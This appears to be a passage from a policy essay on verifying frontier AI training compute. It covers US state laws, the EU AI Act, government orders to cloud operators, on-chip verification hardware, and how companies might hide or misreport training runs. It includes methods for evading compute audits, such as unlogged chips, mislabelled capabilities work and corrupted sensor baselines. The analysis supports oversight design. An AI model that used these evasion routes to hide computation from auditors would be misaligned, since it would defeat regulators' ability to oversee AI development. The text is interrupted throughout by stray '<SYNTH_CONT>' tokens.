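New York's law is similar to California's but somewhat stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it does not. The statement identifies the company and its owners but does not describe individual training runs.

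Under the ownership rule, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, now or in the past five years, so the regulator would learn of a cloud company's larger holdings. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold rises to 50%. Anthropic has published a prospectus for a stock market listing. Once it lists, a minority stake such as Amazon's would no longer appear in its New York statement, though securities filings would still show a large one.

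New York has given enforcement of its act to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The new office there can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for notice of large training runs without a new statute. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not apply to a model that a company trained in Iowa and used only in California.

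The EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to declare a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that level. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's emphasis on publication with the EU's requirement that developers disclose directly to regulators. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model. Under the act as adopted in 2024, it can also fine developers of such models from August 2026. For Alphabet, the ceiling of 3% of annual worldwide revenue would be about $12 billion, too much to treat as a routine expense.

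The European duties, however, apply to models placed on the EU market. The act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes code for Google's search engine meets those conditions. A model that Google used only for research on its next model would have a stronger case, and that is one of the internal uses that people worried about AI risk fear most.

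On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
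- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The signatories have since accepted dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September lunch but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The accord therefore does not cover the two hyperscalers whose own frontier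 work outsiders know least about.

An external auditor could do more than either state law to address the problem of internal runs, if the job included checking whether a company had declared all its large runs. The accord calls instead for an assessment of whether safety controls work. An auditor who tests those controls on the models a company presents may never learn of a model the company leaves out.

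### Breaking a rule, and having no rule to break

Suppose a hyperscaler trains a model far above 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its own chips, and the company's tests show that the model gives expert help with biological weapons. The company keeps using the model internally and tells California that its assessments found no serious risk. It has broken SB 53, but California could act only if it learned that the model existed. An employee might come forward. If none did, an independent measurement of the chips' activity could give the state its first lead, even if it revealed nothing about biology.

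If the same company reported the danger accurately, guarded the model as its published framework promises, and went on training a stronger one, it would break neither state law. Both require developers to describe and manage their risks, but neither sets a level of danger or an amount of computing at which a developer has to stop. No federal law requires permission to train a model, and since Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, no general federal rule has required notice of a large run either. Even a chip that measured this run perfectly would only produce evidence of a lawful run. A chip with a built-in limit wouldn't help either until someone with legal authority chose the limit. Measurements might help a legislature decide whether to set one, which is a reason to want them early.

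The reply about developers' duties therefore answers part of the worry. Google is subject to the same laws as OpenAI, and an extra layer of customer identification inside Google would add little. Legislators, not engineers, would still have to require notice of large runs, including those meant only for internal use, and set penalties large enough to matter to a hyperscaler. But once companies have a duty to declare their runs, someone has to find the ones they leave out. Independent measurement would be most useful when the company is its own operator, because it then holds nearly all the evidence.

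## When a state compels the operator

An operator with no stake in a training run may see it clearly in its billing data and want to report it, but keep quiet because a government has ordered it to. The case for relying on operators assumes they are free to report what they see, but that depends on which government gives the order and what it demands.

A state can give a cloud operator four relevant kinds of order. An order to hand over data gives the state a customer's files or records but leaves the operator free to tell a regulator about a training run. An order to stay silent can remove that freedom. An order to supply computing capacity can cause the training run that a rule is meant to catch. An order to change a product could weaken a safeguard, such as the encryption that hides a customer's work or the function that reports a chip's activity. Most legal instruments provide only one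 or two of these powers, so few could produce a secret training run by themselves.

### Computing on demand

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed soon after the Korean War began, is the American law that could most plausibly require a training run. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2022), the President can require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defence and to perform it ahead of other work. The President can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Congress has gradually widened the meaning of "national defense" to cover natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other emergencies.

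Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can usually turn down an order for something it does not supply. A cloud operator could hardly refuse on that ground if the government wanted to rent 40,000 linked chips, because renting out chips is its business. Government engineers could then use the chips to train a model themselves. Google would have a better argument against an order to have Google DeepMind train a model to the Pentagon's specifications, because it does not ordinarily sell that service. The act also excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to conscript particular researchers.

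Such an order would barely disrupt the largest operators' normal business. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 38,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of Google's capacity at the end of 2025, so Google could probably fill the order without moving any customers. A smaller operator might have to break contracts, but the act protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying.

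*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could go much further, using the act to take so much computing capacity that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The paper acknowledges that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It relies partly on words about controlling distribution "in the marketplace", which come from a subsection on energy supplies, where they limit the President's power. This mistake does not defeat the suggestion, because the general power to allocate services and facilities is nearly as broad. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A President could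 probably make that finding about AI chips today.

The act does not give the government a general power to silence a company, so secrecy would come from classification. If the Pentagon classified the contract, employees who revealed it could go to prison, and a separate statute makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codebreaking. An employee with a security clearance could still complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but not to a newspaper or a state regulator. California's SB 53 would not help much either, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A classified order for computing capacity is therefore the clearest way for the American government to require a large run and forbid the operator to disclose it.

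In early December 2026, the President's power to give such orders under the Defense Production Act was days from expiring. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. It was part of a stopgap spending measure that became law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed the act dozens of times, so any lapse would probably be short. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would rewrite the act and attach conditions to the power over contracts and allocation.

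### Orders for data, and orders to keep quiet

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let the American government direct communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force remain binding until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A company can challenge a directive in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. Members of both parties want to restore the section, but on 18 November it was still unsettled whether the annual defence bill would do so, according to the anoni.net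 community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Without a renewal, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Whether section 702 covers a company that only runs machines has been disputed. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled for a company that denied being the kind of provider the government could direct (FISC 2023, redacted public version). The *New York Times* later reported that the company was a data centre for cloud computing. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include most companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

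Section 702 obliges a company to help collect communications and to keep that collection secret, but it could not require a training run. It also would not stop an operator under a directive from reporting that a customer had used 40,000 chips for three months, provided that the report did not reveal the surveillance.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or similar demand, even if the data are stored in another country. Congress acknowledged in findings reproduced in the U.S. Code (2018) that providers may face conflicting duties, because one country can require a disclosure that another forbids. The act could force an American operator to surrender a customer's records from a data centre in Ireland, but it cannot force the operator to run a computation.

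A court can also forbid a provider to tell anyone that it has received such a demand. In 2016 Microsoft revealed that it had received 2,576 demands with secrecy orders in 18 months, 68% of which had no end date. The Justice Department later restricted the practice. These orders hide the government's interest in a customer, not the customer's training run, though a cautious legal department might assume they cover both and report neither.

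Britain's technical capability notices are orders to change a product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can require a communications company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. A notice could not require a training run, but it could plausibly require a cloud operator to weaken the hardware behind confidential computing. A verifier that depended on the same hardware for accurate readings might then be using something the operator had secretly altered.

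Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law is shorter and vaguer than any of these. It requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep what they know of it secret. If an intelligence agency wanted a model for its own work, the article could plausibly oblige a Chinese operator to provide the chips and keep this secret. It applies less clearly to a purely commercial run, although the authorities have other ways to press an operator. The Chinese government maintains that the law does not oblige companies to break foreign laws. An operator that disputed the article's limits would be unlikely to win in a Chinese court, so the exact wording probably matters less than in Britain or the United States.

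| Instrument | Could it require a training run? | Could it forbid disclosing one? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Yes, most easily by demanding computing capacity | Only in combination with classification |
| Section 702 of FISA (US) | No | No, it protects the secrecy of surveillance |
| CLOUD Act (US) | No | No, but a court can order secrecy about a demand for data |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | No | No, the secrecy covers the notice |
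| National Intelligence Law, Article 7 (China) | Plausibly, for intelligence work | Plausibly, for intelligence work |

### What companies have done under pressure

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. His answer was about data, so it does not show how Microsoft would respond to an order to conceal a training run, but it does show how little an operator can promise a foreign government. Microsoft can promise to contest an American order but not that it will win, and it may be unable to disclose that the order exists.

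Apple resisted a British order by withdrawing a feature. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave it a technical capability notice demanding access to backups that customers had protected with end-to-end encryption, for which Apple holds no key. Two weeks after the *Washington Post* reported the notice in February, Apple stopped offering this encryption for backups in Britain, without confirming why. It took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in April that the basic details of the case should be public. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new notice, limited to British users.

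The secrecy around the first notice failed partly because millions of people could see that a feature had gone. Nobody outside the company would see a comparable change inside a data centre. For example, if a government made an operator alter the software that counts chip-hours, customers' work would run as before.

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon also concerned a product. The company's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,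 publicly refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company's model as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

The government did not use the Defense Production Act. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon made the designation. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, while an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. The dispute is good evidence that a company can refuse, at least for a time. But Anthropic could argue its case in public because the demand was not classified, and it was defending terms it had written and cared about. An operator asked to lend some chips for three months would have less reason to risk its government contracts.

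The government's latest reported intervention was a request rather than an order. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks to the summer and says they also involved Google, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption in question but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

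Neither account identifies a legal power behind the request, and the companies may well have agreed with it. They also depend on the government for contracts and goodwill, so a request can influence them without a threat. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If this is right, the American government already exercises a good deal of control that appears in no statute.

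The talks also bear on the idea that too many people would know about a hidden run for it to stay hidden. The secret held for months, across at least three companies and two government bodies. The comparison is imperfect, because a large run would leave traces for many more people to notice than a few research teams' results did. But people who would report their employer for fraud may stay quiet out of patriotism, or because they agree that disclosure would be dangerous. The NSA asked for less research in this case, but a government that wanted codes broken could ask just as discreetly for a very large computation.

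### The regulator's own government

How much an independent check could add depends on the relationship between the compelling state and the verifier. If the American government orders a run on American chips and also receives the reports about such runs, it would learn nothing new from readings taken directly from the chips. Under Executive Order 14110, the reports went to the Commerce Department, and the President could have told the department to take no action.

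The readings could still help if they went to someone the President does not control, such as a congressional committee or a court. They could also preserve evidence for a later government, if nobody deleted them first. But their usefulness would then depend mainly on who has a legal right to see them. That is for Congress to settle, and better chips would not give it any new power.

### A foreign government

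The European Commission is much more vulnerable when an operator is legally barred from disclosing information. It can fine Google for failing to declare a model, but it cannot stop the US government from ordering Google to keep the model secret. Suppose Google trains a model in Iowa under a classified contract and later sells a version in Europe without declaring the original training run. The Commission would have only Google's documents, which Google's lawyers would have prepared with the secrecy order in mind.

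If the chips sent signed reports straight to the Commission at fixed intervals, the US government could still forbid the reports, but the Commission would notice that they had stopped. Ordering false reports instead would be much harder, because compelling a false statement would raise serious First Amendment problems. The Commission could demand an explanation for the missing reports and keep the model off the market until it received one.

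A gap would not show what happened during it, and network faults or a trade dispute could also cause one. Google could also comply with the secret order on chips it had never enrolled in the scheme. European officials could look for such chips at Google's data centres in Finland or Ireland, but they have no right to enter one in Iowa. The check therefore helps a foreign regulator most with chips on its own territory, where it could add inspections.

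When the United States tries to control American chips abroad, it is the foreign regulator. Under the November export rule, a data centre in Malaysia may have to investigate its customers for the Commerce Department. If the Malaysian government ordered the data centre to accept a Chinese customer and say nothing, the centre's records would be of little use to Washington. But if the chips are Nvidia's, their designer is an American company that Malaysia cannot easily compel. This arrangement suits an on-chip check best, because the operator and the designer answer to different governments.

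### A government bound by a treaty

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, and each had to convince the other that it was complying. Each government would have a reason to cheat and the means to make its operators help. An American verifier would be foolish to rely on a Chinese operator's report, and a Chinese verifier could cite the Defense Production Act and American secrecy law as reasons to distrust an American operator's. Even if the operators were truthful, neither side could tell a truthful report from a compelled one.

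Nuclear inspections show how outside evidence can contradict a government's account. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples pointed to several rounds of separation instead. The plant's managers could not change that chemical evidence, even if they repeated their government's account. Readings from chips would have to be similarly hard for a government to alter.

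A treaty needs an outside check, and that check has to meet the most demanding threat model. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what this would require of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a proposed device in which a separate security processor produces verifiable claims about how an AI chip is used. They want an international body to agree on the design, oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations, as those agencies do with nuclear weapons. A security processor could not report on chips that a government had made without one or kept in an unregistered building.

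### Compelling the chip designer

A state that can compel an operator can usually compel a chip designer too. Google and Amazon each design chips for their own clouds (TPUs and Trainium), so one order to the company would cover both roles. Nvidia is separate from the operators that buy its chips, but it answers to the same government as most of them. On this view, moving the check from the data centre into the chip only changes who receives the order.

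The objection is correct when the operator and the designer are both subject to the compelling state, as Google is to the United States, and no other party is involved in the chip. It fails in the Malaysian case. In cases between these two, much depends on what the designer can still change after the chips leave the factory. New circuits take a year or more to design and make and do not affect chips already in use, but new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, can reach all of those chips within days. A state therefore gains less by compelling a designer that cannot change the firmware alone, for example because parties in several countries each hold part of the key that approves updates.

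A state could also interfere during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices and imaging their circuits in detail. If inspectors test a fraction p of the devices, and n of the devices are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If one device in 1,000 is tested, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Training a frontier model on compromised chips would take tens of thousands of them, so the sample would almost certainly include at least one. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

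Sampling also detects only devices that differ from the approved design. If a state had planted a weakness in the design itself, every sample would contain it and still match. Aarne and Petrie take this possibility seriously, and mention the long-standing suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Their main remedies are open designs, international review in which engineers justify each choice, and a new design made jointly from the start.

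For countries that cannot cooperate even that far, they suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each rival bloc. All information would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. An American order to the American designer would then leave the Chinese processor unaffected. In their illustration, the added cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Both sides would still have to trust the sealed enclosure around the processors, and nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible. No company sells anything like this today, so the objection that a state could compel the designer mostly stands for current chips.

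Some on-chip mechanisms would restrict a chip's use as well as report on it. If a chip stops working unless someone remotely renews its licence, a state that controls the licence can switch off computers in another country. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc make the security processors for the other's chips, because it could use hidden flaws to restrict them. Chinese officials already suspect something similar, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches.

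The power a remote limit would add depends on who runs the chips. When a German company rents TPUs in Google's cloud, the US government can already order Google to cut it off, and Google can do so within minutes, so a limit built into the TPU would make little difference. When Google sells TPUs to a company that runs them in its own building, the US government has no such control, and a remote limit would create it. The objection is therefore weakest for chips that their designer keeps in-house, and gets stronger as Google sells more TPUs abroad.

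A chip that only reports usage cannot shut anything down, though its reports might reveal how much computing a rival's laboratories use. Designers could instead fix a limit in the hardware that nobody, including any government, could tighten remotely, but the limit would become outdated as algorithms improved.

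## When the operator misreports

Relying on cloud operators as enforcers also assumes that they report truthfully when no government is forcing them to misreport. Outright lying is probably not the most common way that assumption fails.

| Kind of misreporting | Example at a cloud operator | Are the reported figures false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Two teams log the same chips, or each leaves it to the other | Yes, by accident |
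| Favourable classification | Work that makes a model more capable appears as safety research | Debatable |
| Omission | The report covers paying customers but not the operator's own laboratory | No |
| Falsification | Someone alters the logs before an auditor reads them | Yes, on purpose |
| Undeclared capacity | Some chips appear in no inventory | Only the total |

Honest errors are inevitable when an operator reports on millions of chips. Google mixes several generations of TPU with Nvidia GPUs, so any total depends on how it converts between chip types, and some chips are always idle as spares or under repair. A deliberate understatement can go undetected if it is no larger than these errors.

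A favourable classification does not require a false number. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which put the cost of its V3 model at under $6 million. The figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek disclosed that the figure covered only the final training run, but a regulator with a $10 million threshold and a loose definition of "cost" would still have classified the model as below the threshold.

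Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including discarded versions and "teacher" models like R1, and would require an itemised report that justifies each exemption. But they would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it. A company near a threshold would want to describe as much work as possible as safety research, and an auditor would have to judge the purpose of that research because a meter can't measure it.

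A regulator's options also depend on who inside the company is hiding a training run. If executives are hiding it, they control the staff who write the logs, the internal auditors and the lawyers who prepare the filing, so the regulator needs evidence from other sources. If a research team is hiding it from the executives, perhaps to keep chips that the company has promised for another use, the executives and the regulator share an interest in finding it. A penalty on the company then works fairly well, because it gives the executives a reason to search their own logs. It may do much less when the executives already know about the run.

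### Declared and undeclared use

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide a verifier's work into two jobs, which apply to a company as well as to a state. The verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing comply with the rules, and it has to rule out undeclared ones. Each job has two parts:

- For declared uses, the verifier checks that models and their outputs came about as claimed. It also checks that the models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
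- For undeclared uses, it checks that the declarations account for all the capacity of known data centres. It also looks for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

If all the checks pass, nobody can have broken the rules on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months.

A company that wanted to cheat would target the weakest check. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false log and a 20% chance of noticing chips that never write to the log. The company would use unlogged chips rather than falsify its logs, and its overall chance of being caught would be 20%. Baker and colleagues note one exception to this rule of thumb, in which a company commits several violations that are each too small for the relevant check to catch but add up to a large one.

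For a hyperscaler, the weakest check is probably the one on known data centres. A secret site would have to hide its electricity use and receive chips that nobody else had recorded. Google, for example, has no need to take that risk because it already has so much capacity in known data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: functions built into the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could probably get round the technical sources until researchers solve a long list of problems. For example, Kimpson (2026) found in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that a sensor can fail without any alarm if the operator corrupts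 the recording of permitted work that the verifier uses for comparison. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

### Compute disclosures with an outside auditor

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. The most detailed plan for verifying them at AI companies comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier developers to slow down. Its *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and customer service, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would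 have to check that the computing they can see matches the reported division, and that the company is not using any that they cannot see. Baker and colleagues describe much the same two tasks.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a disclosure would work:

1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research, the log also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job.
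2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, estimates how much capacity was idle, and sorts the work by whether it makes models more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. A project's chance of selection would depend on how much computing it used. If mislabelled work makes up a share s of the computing in that class, the chance that the sample includes some of it is roughly

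1 − (1 − s)<sup>30</sup>

This comes to 96% when s is 10%, but only 45% when s is 2%. Six consecutive fortnightly reports would raise the second figure to about 97%. But the sample can only include projects in the log. The company also writes the descriptions, so a reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project.

Much depends on the definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't escape by adjusting or renaming their activities. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a partial solution, in which the government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research and to publish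 the code and results. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors.

Anthropic has voluntarily published a snapshot of how it allocates its own computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations check the figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Until they do, the snapshot is an ordinary self-report.

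At present, a company has little reason to distort such a figure, because nothing depends on it. It would have a reason if a law or an agreement used the figures to slow it down. In a newsletter post with the same title as their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing. In their example, a company under no restrictions uses about 64% for it. They argue that the basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They worry most that companies would use outside computing that the log doesn't cover or misclassify capabilities research, both of which can happen without explicit deception. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

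### What an error of 6% leaves room for

The 6% is a projection, and Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. The figure applies to the computing that an AI company uses, which is fairly clear for a developer that rents everything, such as Anthropic. For Google, it could mean either the chips that Google DeepMind uses or Google's whole fleet.

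The choice makes a large difference. At 40% of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 H100-equivalents

This is somewhat less than the 38,000 in earlier examples, which assumed 34% of peak speed. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations needs ten times as many chips.

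| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of Google's fleet (5 million) | Share of Google DeepMind's use (1.6 million) | Share of a campus like Abilene (510,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 32,000 | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 320,000 | 6.4% | 20% | 63% |

If the 6% is a share of all the computing in the disclosure, a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Google's whole fleet would take up about a tenth of the margin, so Google could fit in nine such runs at the same time. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would barely exceed the margin, leaving a gap of 6.4%, and an auditor would struggle to persuade a court that the gap was a training run and not a bad conversion ratio.

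If the audit covered only Google DeepMind's computing, the larger run would stand out clearly. But Google could then move the run to the other 3.4 million H100-equivalents, which would be outside the audit. The auditor would also have to rely on Google to say which computing belongs to DeepMind.

If the errors were random, averaging six independent fortnightly reports would cut an error of 6% to under 2.5%. But Dean and Larsen's figure allows for a company that is trying to mislead the auditor. Such a company would push every report in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel out.

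Checking one site at a time would help more. In a building with 50,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take up nearly two-thirds of the capacity, far beyond any plausible accounting error. A company could spread the work over many sites, but the run would be slower and more people would have to handle it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checks between rival states, also says that verifying only aggregates, such as the split between training and serving users, would probably not be sufficient.

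Outside estimates are a weak check on what operators report. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval for Google DeepMind's chip use that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide. That many chips could do more than four runs of 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The estimate could reveal that a company had reported only half its use, but not that it had left out a single run.

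### When a penalty deters

If audits will miss some false reports, the penalty for the ones they catch has to make up for it. A company that weighs only money will report truthfully if

q × L > G

where q is the chance that the authorities discover the false report, L is everything the company would then lose, and G is what it gains by misreporting. L includes fines, lost contracts and delays to its products.

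G, the company's gain from hiding a run, depends on the rule. If the law requires only notice of a run, the company avoids some paperwork and perhaps some scrutiny, so a modest penalty may be enough to deter it. If the law forbids the run or limits its size, the company gains whatever the model is worth to it. A company would train the model only if it were worth more than the cost of training, so that cost is a reasonable lower estimate of the model's worth.

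At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, and one of 10<sup>27</sup> about $1.4 billion. An operator that owns its chips pays less than the rental price but gives up the rent it could have charged. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.7% of the cost of the smaller run. Even if the state were certain to discover a violation, a single fine would deter a company only if it expected to gain less than $1 million from it.

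With a one-in-three chance of discovery, L would have to exceed $420 million for the smaller run and $4.2 billion for the larger. With a one-in-ten chance, the figures rise to $1.4 billion and $14 billion. The European Union's maximum penalty, about $12 billion for Alphabet, exceeds all of these figures except the last, but a regulator might well impose less.

Raising q can be easier than raising L. Executives also act on the chance of discovery they expect, which may be far below the real one.

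### Volkswagen and the test it could recognise

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides during the test, but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. American regulators relied largely on manufacturers' own tests and repeated a sample of them, but the software detected the repeated tests too. Volkswagen lost an enormous amount when the deception came out, so its executives and engineers must have thought discovery unlikely.

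In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements they had taken on ordinary roads with equipment carried in the cars. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. In August 2015, an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told California officials that the cars behaved differently on the road than in tests. The company confessed the next month, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Its total costs worldwide passed €30 billion.

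So a large company with a valuable reputation kept up a deliberate deception for years, even though a number of its engineers and managers knew. An inspection whose method the company knew in advance missed the fraud, but measuring the cars' emissions in normal use revealed it. One scandal does not show how common such fraud is. Volkswagen was also easier to catch than a cloud operator would be. Anyone could rent one of its cars and measure its emissions on the road, but nobody can rent the cluster on which Google DeepMind trains its models. The cars also exceeded the limit many times over, while a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would change Google's total by 0.6%.

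### What Microsoft left out

A 2025 case involving a hyperscaler is closer to omission than to fraud. In July, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work.

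In August, ProPublica reported on a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department earlier that year. The plan mentioned escorted access for staff without the usual screening, but not that some of them were foreign or worked in China. Microsoft maintained that it had followed the government's rules and disclosed the escort process. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, told ProPublica that he probably should have known about the arrangement.

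ProPublica did not show that the engineers had done any damage, or that Microsoft had set out to deceive anyone. The plan also concerned who maintained the computers, not what the computers did. The example is still useful because the Defense Department had more power over Microsoft than most regulators have over an operator. It was a huge customer with its own security experts, and it could have asked where the engineers were. But the plan was accurate, though incomplete, and gave officials little reason to ask. A report on computing could mislead a regulator in the same way if it described "internal research workloads" without mentioning that one was a frontier training run.

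### Evidence that liability and insiders work

Most large companies probably do not commit serious fraud in a given year. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that only about a third of such frauds are detected. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Its clients all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely, and this scrutiny exposed hidden frauds.

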